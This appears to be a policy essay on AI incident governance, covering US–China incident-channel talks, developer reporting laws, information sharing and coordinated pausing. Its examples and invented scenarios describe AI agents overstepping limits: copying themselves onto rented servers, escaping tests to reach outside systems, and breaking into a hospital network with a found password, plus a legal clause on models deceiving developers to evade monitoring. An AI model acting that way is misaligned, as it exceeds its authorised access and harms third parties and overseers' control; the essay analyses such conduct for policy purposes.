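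One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose a government could order cloud companies to cut the model off. An invented set of ratings might make this power applicable and necessary but not available without preparation, with 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects, since the order would also disrupt other customers. The scenario's severity might be 2. Whether the power counts depends on the government's aims:

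| Rule | What it requires | Does the order count? |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | No |
| No substitute | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | Same as above, with scenario severity 3 | No |

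A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes that rule. If the order passed the no-regret rule in 14 of 28 scenarios, it would score 50%. A government can change its aims without asking the experts to redo their ratings.

In a small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most scoring rules. They ranked lower when only decisive actions counted. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system, the highest share. Coordination may therefore help in many crises without being enough to end them. The raters thought governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 capabilities at once, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail.

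Mengesha and colleagues describe these numbers as illustrative. Their own team supplied the ratings, which cover only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids forecasting, but the result then depends on which scenarios are chosen. The method also assumes a generally competent government and has no criteria for which event should trigger action. Gomez and colleagues' criteria could be used for this. Both papers came out of the same research programme, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, so their agreement on the need for preparation is not independent confirmation.

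The Australian case, which was outside the pilot, offers some support for this. Services Australia had a cybersecurity team that could investigate, but the warning still took nine days to reach the officials responsible for AI and national cybersecurity. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting rules are written on the assumption that whoever receives a report can act on it, and they advise governments to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand. Naming the recipient in advance would take little effort.

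They also suggest that allies exchange their scenario collections, which describe threats without revealing intelligence. Rivals could plausibly do the same to find out whether they are preparing for the same accidents, though each government would still have to hide which of its own responses it expected to fail.

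## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, nearly three years after their presidents first agreed that officials should talk about AI. The one-sentence announcement did not define an incident, name who would answer a message or state what either side would have to do next. Researchers have proposed quite different answers to these questions.

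### From Geneva to Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the talks in Geneva the following May. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and that the Chinese rebuked Washington for its "restrictions and pressure". A first meeting about safety was unlikely to get China to admit to misuse or the Americans to bargain away export controls. No second round followed under Biden.

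The next result was the presidents' November 2024 statement that humans should control any use of nuclear weapons. Each government made a promise about its own conduct, but the statement doesn't specify what event would require contact, what message to send, or how to check compliance. It also doesn't rule out a president ordering a launch because an AI system misread radar data and reported an incoming missile, since a human would still have made the decision.

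President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards a Chinese spokesman said the two had agreed on talks between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected that discussions would start within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" for keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors. The first session of the AI dialogue took place about four months later.

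Karson and Koh saw signs that both governments were increasingly worried about the same risks. In their account, the Trump administration changed its approach after the American company Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos. Xi had repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and had recently singled out "technological loss of control". China's 2025 emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

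By September, Bessent could also cite the Hugging Face break-in. He met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent wanted to discuss protocols next so that both sides could agree on the main dangers, and he mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also mentioned the spread of biological weapons capabilities.

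### One agreement in two wordings

The White House published its account of the agreement on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
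| Status of the talks | Established | The two sides agree to establish them |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The last difference could cause trouble because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. If a drone running simple software went astray, an official who did not want to report it could argue that no super intelligence was involved. The governments could prevent this by adding a line saying that "super intelligence" and "AI" mean the same thing.

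They also have not published a threshold for using the channel. The Chinese text carried by China Youth Online uses *shijian*, which can mean any event as well as an incident. Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents, and UDN describes a channel for major, sudden ones. Both sides therefore seem to want to exclude minor failures, but neither has said publicly which failures count as minor.

### Shenzhen and the missing details

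In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to alert each other directly to serious incidents and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced the next day that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

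Bessent also told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. In the Chinese account, quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, a broader principle that does not mention military operations. Bessent's version also covers only "major" operations, which might exclude a drone sinking a patrol boat by mistake.

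Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or prolong a war. Brookings and Tsinghua have tried to supply some through their games, but have published little about what the players did.

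The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### A new line or a rule for the old ones

Shortly after the Geneva meeting, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggested either a dedicated AI hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing hotlines. Karson and Koh want a dedicated line. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing forum to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The last two proposals should not count as independent support for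 each other, because both come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, and Karson Elmgren worked on both, signing the one with Koh as just "Karson".

| Choice | Ruhl | Karson and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | Announced by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | New line, or a rule for existing ones | New line | Standing dialogue that sets up notification procedures | A channel and a dialogue |
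| Coverage and hosts | Civilian and military AI | Civilian agencies | Civilian and military subgroups | Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue; channel staff unnamed |
| Duty to notify | Agreement modelled on that of 1971 | Voluntary | Procedures to be agreed | Not stated |
| Incidents covered | Accidents and unexpected behaviour; perhaps also notice of training runs | Sudden events that need an urgent, large-scale response | Definitions to be agreed | "AI" or "SI" incidents |

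A rule for using existing lines in AI incidents would be quicker to agree on, and the leaders' telephone link already reaches the people who decide about war. But the defence telephone link is slow to set up, and Karson and Koh point out that neither link has staff who could judge what an AI incident means. A duty officer who has never heard of model weights will not know whether to alert anyone when a company reports their theft.

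A specialist line could fall out of use if the two sides kept it only for emergencies. Karson and Koh propose that its staff regularly exchange ordinary technical information. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology also argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The two governments could also combine the options, with specialists exchanging facts on a new line and a short rule letting either president phone the other about the same incident if the other side seemed to be preparing to retaliate.

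### Diplomats, soldiers or trade officials

Karson and Koh would have civilian agencies run the line because political quarrels are more likely to disrupt military contacts. On the American side, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the nuclear risk centre, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and has the technical knowledge that the diplomats lack. The Cyberspace Administration is also close to the top leadership, and Karson and Koh hope its specialists could receive a notice without first referring it to political superiors.

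This design suits incidents involving a runaway program better than those involving a weapon. If an American drone killed a Chinese pilot, the State Department would have to get the facts from the navy before it could send them to China. Godek and Elmgren would use the existing military channels, including the maritime talks and the defence telephone link, for AI accidents in the physical world. The military officers using those channels would know what had happened, but the channels have been suspended before.

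So far the two governments have given the subject to trade officials. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, says that Bessent and He Lifeng set up the AI dialogue under the mechanism for trade talks. Both men are senior and already meet regularly, which is an advantage over the Geneva format, but they also handle the disputes most likely to interrupt the dialogue. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs out in January 2027. A technical office that kept exchanging messages during a tariff fight would be much safer than a channel that only Bessent or He could open.

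### Whether notice should be a duty

Karson and Koh want notices to be voluntary, and they avoid the word "reporting" because it suggests regulation. A voluntary agreement is easier to sign, and a government that didn't send a notice would not have to explain a broken promise. The 1971 accidents agreement, which Ruhl would copy, instead makes notification a duty.

A duty on governments to pass on warnings would improve only one of the four steps needed for a warning to be useful. Suppose that in 60% of cases a company recognises within a day that its agent has caused harm abroad, and that it tells its government in 70% of those. The government passes on half of the cases it hears about, and staff at the receiving desk read the notice and get it to the right official 80% of the time. With these invented figures, a useful warning arrives about 17% of the time. A binding rule that made governments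 pass on 90% of what they heard would raise this to 30%. If companies also told their governments about every case they recognised, it would rise to 43%.

Karson and Koh accept that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but think that improving them first would take too long. They are probably right, since the two governments can agree on a form and a contact desk while they improve the reports sent to it.

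Ruhl suggested that an agreement might also require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. In 2024, an order from President Biden required American companies to tell their own government about certain training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Training runs are also very different from accidents, and giving notice of them would show a rival how fast a laboratory was advancing.

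### Which incidents, and whose

Karson and Koh would count as incidents only sudden events that endanger life or property and demand an urgent, large-scale response. This definition leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and would keep the number of messages low. But it might exclude break-ins like those of 2026, which needed no large-scale response. A similar break-in at a Chinese ministry could arouse great suspicion even if it did no damage.

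A better threshold for rivals would therefore also account for the chance that the other side will misread an incident. Each side could notify the other if an AI system under its jurisdiction had entered the other's government, military or infrastructure networks, even if it had done no harm. Officials could report less urgent cases in a weekly message, so that alerts would still be taken seriously.

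Deciding whether the line should cover deliberate attacks is harder. Karson and Koh would exclude incidents that are clearly adversarial and attributed to a state, and would not let the two sides use the line to argue about who was responsible. This would keep the line from becoming another place to exchange accusations. But at the start of an incident, when an explanation is most useful, the victim often does not know whether it is an attack. The 1971 agreement covered "unexplained" incidents as well as accidents. An AI agreement could do the same, and the two sides could move a case to other channels once either formally blamed the other's government.

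Karson and Koh also prefer a bilateral channel, because the United States and China lead in AI and more members would bring more agendas. Beijing, however, says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. A bilateral channel would not have helped Australia in 2026. It would also only partly cover one of Ruhl's scenarios, in which an AI system built in a third country starts accumulating resources on global stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing could warn each other, but they would need another way to reach the country that could switch the system off.

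### Drones that lose contact

In Ruhl's other scenario, an uncrewed American weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that its behaviour is unintended. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the American government, proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement for such cases, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ruhl reports that CNAS later developed the idea in more detail, with money from a fund that Ruhl manages. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry.

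Some of that agreement would transfer easily. Navies could ban the same dangerous manoeuvres for uncrewed vessels, and the yearly review would have plenty of evidence, because drones can record their own movements. The special signals would need more work, because an uncrewed boat would have to recognise a signal itself or relay it to an operator who might be thousands of kilometres away. In Ruhl's scenario, the link to that operator has failed.

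Because outsiders can rarely tell whether a drone uses AI, the rules would work better if they applied to all uncrewed craft. An officer could then invoke them on sight. The most useful notice about a lost drone would give its last position, its heading, whether it was armed and how long it could keep going.

The owner could also give the other side permission to disable the drone. That would make the claim of an accident more believable, since a government that had sent the drone to attack would not want to lose it. But the American navy would dislike this because China might keep the wreck and study it. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, so the permission would have to depend on a promise to return the drone.

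### A sample notice

Karson and Koh recommend a standard template and suggest building it from existing classifications of AI incidents, such as the OECD's reporting framework. The invented notice below shows what a notice based on it might contain. In this scenario, an American company's test agent has copied itself onto rented servers and is trying stolen passwords at shipping firms in several countries, including China, and Washington sends the notice to Beijing.

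| Field | Entry | Use to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Status | First notice; facts incomplete; update within six hours | Explains the gaps |
| Type, from an agreed list | AI agent acting outside its operator's limits | Shows which specialists to call |
| Start | About 02:00 UTC, 3 March | Tells network staff where to begin in their records |
| Possible effects | Login systems of shipping firms; network addresses attached | Helps staff recognise the intrusion |
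| Still active? | Yes, on some rented servers | Warns of further attempts |
| Ordered by a government? | No | None by itself, since an attacker would also write "No" |
| Confirmed by | The developer | Indicates how reliable the notice is |
| Action under way | Test stopped; cloud companies closing the servers | Can be compared with later traffic |
| Suggested action | Block the addresses; keep all records | Limits the harm and preserves evidence |
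| Contact | Technical duty desk, by text or voice | Gives specialists someone to ask |

The network addresses are the most convincing part of the notice. China can check whether the intrusion comes from them and whether it stops when the servers shut down. A spy agency that handed over its full list of addresses would end its own operation. But it could list only some and keep using the rest, so Chinese investigators should become more suspicious if the same kind of intrusion continued from other addresses.

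The notice omits information about the model's weights, design and test scores, because a shipping firm does not need it to defend itself. It also leaves out how the agent escaped, which is harder to justify if the agent used a previously unknown flaw in software that Chinese firms run. Those firms would need to protect themselves, but a full description would give Chinese hackers a new tool. Washington could name the product and suggest a temporary precaution, then release the details once the manufacturer had fixed the flaw, though even the product's name would give a skilled team a hint.

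The "confirmed by" field helps protect intelligence sources, because a government can enter "not yet confirmed" without revealing who noticed the problem. But if Washington knew of an incident only because it had tapped a Chinese official's phone, it would probably still say nothing.

### Warn first, or set limits

Karson and Koh argue for starting with a narrow line because it is among the least demanding tools available, imposes no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage. Others think this would not address the main danger. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 after the September summit that the two countries could set up incident notification and also draw red lines around high-risk conduct. Li described AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma in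 which neither side will stop alone because each fears losing the initiative. China might learn of an American accident through a warning line, but the line would not remove the pressure to hurry that made the accident more likely.

Some American politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027.

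Each government needs a way to check that its rival is keeping to limits like these, and neither has anything that does for AI what radar does for missiles. The limits also need definitions, because a ban on releasing systems that might escape control means little until both sides agree on what counts as losing control. Routine work on incident notices would help them reach that agreement. But Li's objection still applies, since two governments with a working warning system may feel less urgency about preventing incidents. The 2024 nuclear statement also shows that they can sometimes agree on a simple red line before they have a warning system or a way to verify compliance.

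Another objection is that Beijing will not answer. Ruhl concedes that China has ignored crisis links even during crises, and treats this as a reason to work harder on the habit of using them. Karson and Koh expect shared fear to help, because a government that expects to need warnings itself has less reason to suspend the channel as leverage. This is plausible for a runaway agent of unknown origin, but less so when China already blames the United States. Even if no minister would take a call, a written notice would still reach a Chinese specialist. Getting Beijing to send a notice about a Chinese company's mistake will be harder than getting it to answer one.

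Chinese officials suspect the opposite, that Washington will use safety talks to slow China down. Li wrote that responsible countries should not use core technologies as bargaining chips. American officials openly want to keep their lead. In an interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he defended tighter limits on chips.

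However, a voluntary notice about accidents would not slow a Chinese laboratory. Notice of training runs might reveal how far behind the laboratory was, as might an exchange of testing methods if officials were careless. A Chinese negotiator who distrusts Washington therefore has good reason to refuse Ruhl's clause on training runs, but much less reason to refuse the incident line. Karson and Koh worry instead that China would demand concessions in return for taking part. Because trade negotiators are in charge of the dialogue, either side could easily bargain over the channel along with chips and tariffs.

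## What AI developers tell each other and their governments

The US government can't warn China about a runaway AI agent until someone reports it, and that will usually have to be the company running the agent. American developers have agreed to exchange some safety information, and laws in California, the European Union and China require developers to make some reports to governments. Several developers have also called for a joint slowdown. None of these arrangements was designed to get a warning to a rival state.

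### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, launched in July 2023, for companies that build the most capable AI models. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing and mostly voluntary exchange of knowledge, such as a new way to get past a model's safeguards. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an event and repairing the damage. After the Hugging Face break-in, explaining to other developers how the agents got online would count as information sharing, informing a regulator as incident reporting, and shutting the agents down as incident response.

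The Forum wants to keep these apart because companies will report fewer problems if they expect a penalty for each one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine American industries and found few systems that serve both learning and punishment. Aviation, for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow legal duties, but the aviation example suggests their argument is sound.

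The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information of three types:

- flaws, such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without supervision

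The exchange is confidential, and recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as testing models and detecting attacks. But once a company's researchers learn that a rival's model can do something new, they know it is possible, and the rule can't make them forget it. Accidents don't fit neatly into the agreement's categories, which describe weaknesses and dangers rather than events.

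Outsiders know little about how much information passes through this system. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which checks companies' safety practices, found the details of its use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this helped them improve their models' security. Unlike the American nuclear risk centre, the paper gives no count of messages.

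Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all Chinese developers are outside the agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies but has not named any. It does not take part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides it presented at a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). If a Chinese company found a flaw that also affected American models, it would have no agreed way to tell the Forum's members.

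### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

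The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. The deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, and it can update its first report later. Meta declined to sign the code that month, but the Act's reporting requirement also applies to companies that don't sign.

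China's 2025 emergency plan mainly covers how party and government bodies should prepare and respond, and sets no separate deadline for AI developers. The shortest Chinese deadlines are in cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, for organisations whose networks suffer an incident. Wei and Heim also mention a 2023 regulation that requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content", which concerns what a model writes rather than an agent that escapes.

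| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Developer to a suitable authority | Critical incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developer to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
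| EU code of practice | Signatory to the same bodies | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| China's emergency plan | Mainly government bodies to higher levels | Emergencies, including AI security | None specific to AI developers |
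| China's cybersecurity rules | Network operator to the authorities | Incident rated "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |

The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the form assumes the company already knows the cause. The code largely addresses this problem by having companies report in stages, and OpenAI drew the same lesson from the Australian breach.

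An event may also count as an incident under one set of rules but not another. OpenAI has both a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, and an older Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An OpenAI employee may therefore have to judge the same event twice. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's account of a private meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, says that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act settles whether a report should automatically lead to regulatory action. Companies that don't know the consequences of reporting have a reason to read the criteria narrowly.

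### Pausing together

A report tells others about a danger but does not commit them to doing anything. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an agreed response among competitors in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps, which an invented case can illustrate:

1. Company A tests a new model for dangerous capabilities and finds that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen.
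2. A pauses some of its work, such as further training or release.
3. A notifies companies B and C, which pause related work of their own.
4. The companies study the capability and develop precautions.
5. Each resumes only when it meets an agreed safety threshold.

The third step is the most demanding, because B and C must stop even though their own models may not have failed any test. They might suspect that A has fallen behind and wants to hold them up. The scheme also can't help if the tests miss a danger, and A might test less thoroughly if a bad result would stop its business. Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to make the scheme work: public pressure, a contract between developers, an auditor that they all use, and a legal requirement. An auditor could confirm A's finding without showing B and C the model, which would ease their suspicion better than a contract alone.

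In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading American AI companies asked their government to support the tools for a coordinated slowdown, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) reports. They did not ask for an immediate pause. InfoCom adds that such a system would need rules for what triggers a slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the limits end.

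The heads of the companies followed in September. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because he feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal.

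*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. OpenAI has also promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards and to support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. These promises lack the trigger and the matching pause that Alaga and Schuett's scheme requires.

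OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes that pause. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused more broadly after a research model gained limited internet access, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In Alaga and Schuett's terms, OpenAI took the second step, but no agreement required its rivals to take the third.

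On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

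The Forum's agreement comes closer to binding several companies, since it restricts how recipients use what they receive, but no member has to send anything. The laws bind many developers, but only require them to report to governments. No public commitment obliges one developer to pause because another has found a danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Such a law could bind American companies even if they don't trust each other.

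### Competition law and rivals' motives

An agreement between competitors to slow down can look like an illegal agreement to restrict output. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making such an illegal agreement. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the agreement could harm paying subscribers. Public endorsements of the same idea do not prove that the companies agreed on anything, but the suit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage contact between them.

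Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal view, companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption deserved deep suspicion, because the two together could shut out challengers.

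Lehane and Amodei may both be right, since they were discussing different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which American regulators said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. That reasoning plausibly covers a warning about a jailbreak or an escaped agent, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In the invented case, company A could probably warn B and C under existing law, but an agreement among all three to stop would carry much more legal risk. The companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask beforehand whether the department would object. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

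Holland & Knight also list trade secrets and liability among the risks. Leaving out a model's weights and design protects most secrets, as it does in a notice between governments. Liability is harder to deal with, because an early warning is also a written admission that a victim's lawyer could use. Lawmakers can keep reports confidential, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. But broad legal immunity would leave an injured hospital or patient without redress. Confidentiality clauses in contracts also often stop the company that built a model and the company using it from seeing each other's data. The experts at the Future Society's meeting suggested voiding non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to keep hazards from being reported to the authorities.

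Competitors also doubt the motives behind the slowdown. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's proposal another attempt by established companies to shape the rules. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times described it as a way to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Embedded evaluators could show whether Anthropic had slowed down but not why, and a Chinese company would have to trust evaluators whom its American rival had let in. A warning about a particular flaw requires less trust, because the recipient can test its own model for it.

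### An urgent line inside one government

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests adapting Critical Information Communications (CRITIC), an American system for urgent intelligence, to warnings about AI. The US government set up CRITIC in 1959 to alert the president and other senior officials to grave threats. In its first year, the system cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one.

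According to a 1979 description, which may be out of date, any government official could write an urgent message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it to its final recipients. An automated system sent it to all of them at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still holds exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let contractors write messages too. The proposal would also let any technical employee halt a training run, so a junior engineer would not have to persuade a chain of managers before anyone acted. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

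The design assumes the government runs the AI project. An engineer at a private company has no access to a classified network, so the company would need a government duty desk it could call at any hour. The desk would also have to filter out false alarms. CRITIC only carries news upwards within one government, so an official would still have to remove secret material from the warning and decide whether to send it to China.

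### From an engineer to Beijing

Suppose a Californian company is testing an agent that collects medical statistics. On 1 March the agent finds an exposed password and uses it to enter the appointment system of a hospital in Chengdu. Nobody told it to do this, and the company doesn't notice.

On 4 March the hospital's staff find the intrusion. China's cybersecurity rules require them to report a serious enough intrusion within one hour if the hospital's network counts as critical infrastructure, and probably within four if it doesn't. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented American servers, but they can't tell whether it came from a spy, a criminal or a failed test.

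On 10 March an engineer in California sees an unfamiliar Chinese address in a log and tells the company's security team. By 13 March the team is sure that the company's agent was responsible for the break-in. If the break-in is a critical safety incident, and the deadline is counted from the day the team is sure, SB 53 gives the company until 28 March to tell California. Under the law, Chinese officials could know about the break-in for 24 days before any American official does.

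It could also be much longer, because the agent injured nobody. The company would probably not have to report the incident to California unless the agent had deceived it in the way the law describes. Even if the agent had disrupted the emergency ward, the 24-hour rule might not apply until someone was hurt. If the company also sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU code, the five-day limit for serious breaches might apply, though it is unclear whether a break-in at a Chinese hospital would count.

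| Step | Deadline | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer notices the intrusion | None | Nobody reads the log; OpenAI took 54 days to record the Australian breach |
| Engineer tells the company | The company's own rules | The engineer is unsure, or fears blame |
| Company tells California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Lawyers decide that the event does not qualify |
| California tells Washington | None; the state may pass reports on | The state office does not see the diplomatic danger |
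| Company tells Washington directly | None under a federal AI law | Nobody at the company knows whom to call |
| Washington tells Beijing | None published | Agencies disagree about whether to admit it |
| Beijing tells the hospital | None published | The notice stays with the diplomats |

The company could avoid most of these steps by writing to the hospital on 13 March and copying the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though SB 53 does not require this. The company's lawyers might object to admitting a break-in, and the hospital might mistake an email from an unknown American company for a scam. Chinese officials would find a notice from Washington through the incident channel more credible, provided the two governments had agreed that a harmless break-in was worth reporting.

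Even a company that told everyone on 13 March would be nine days behind the hospital. Reporting deadlines can't shorten that delay, because they start only when the company knows what its agent has done. To find out sooner, the company would have to watch its agents more closely.
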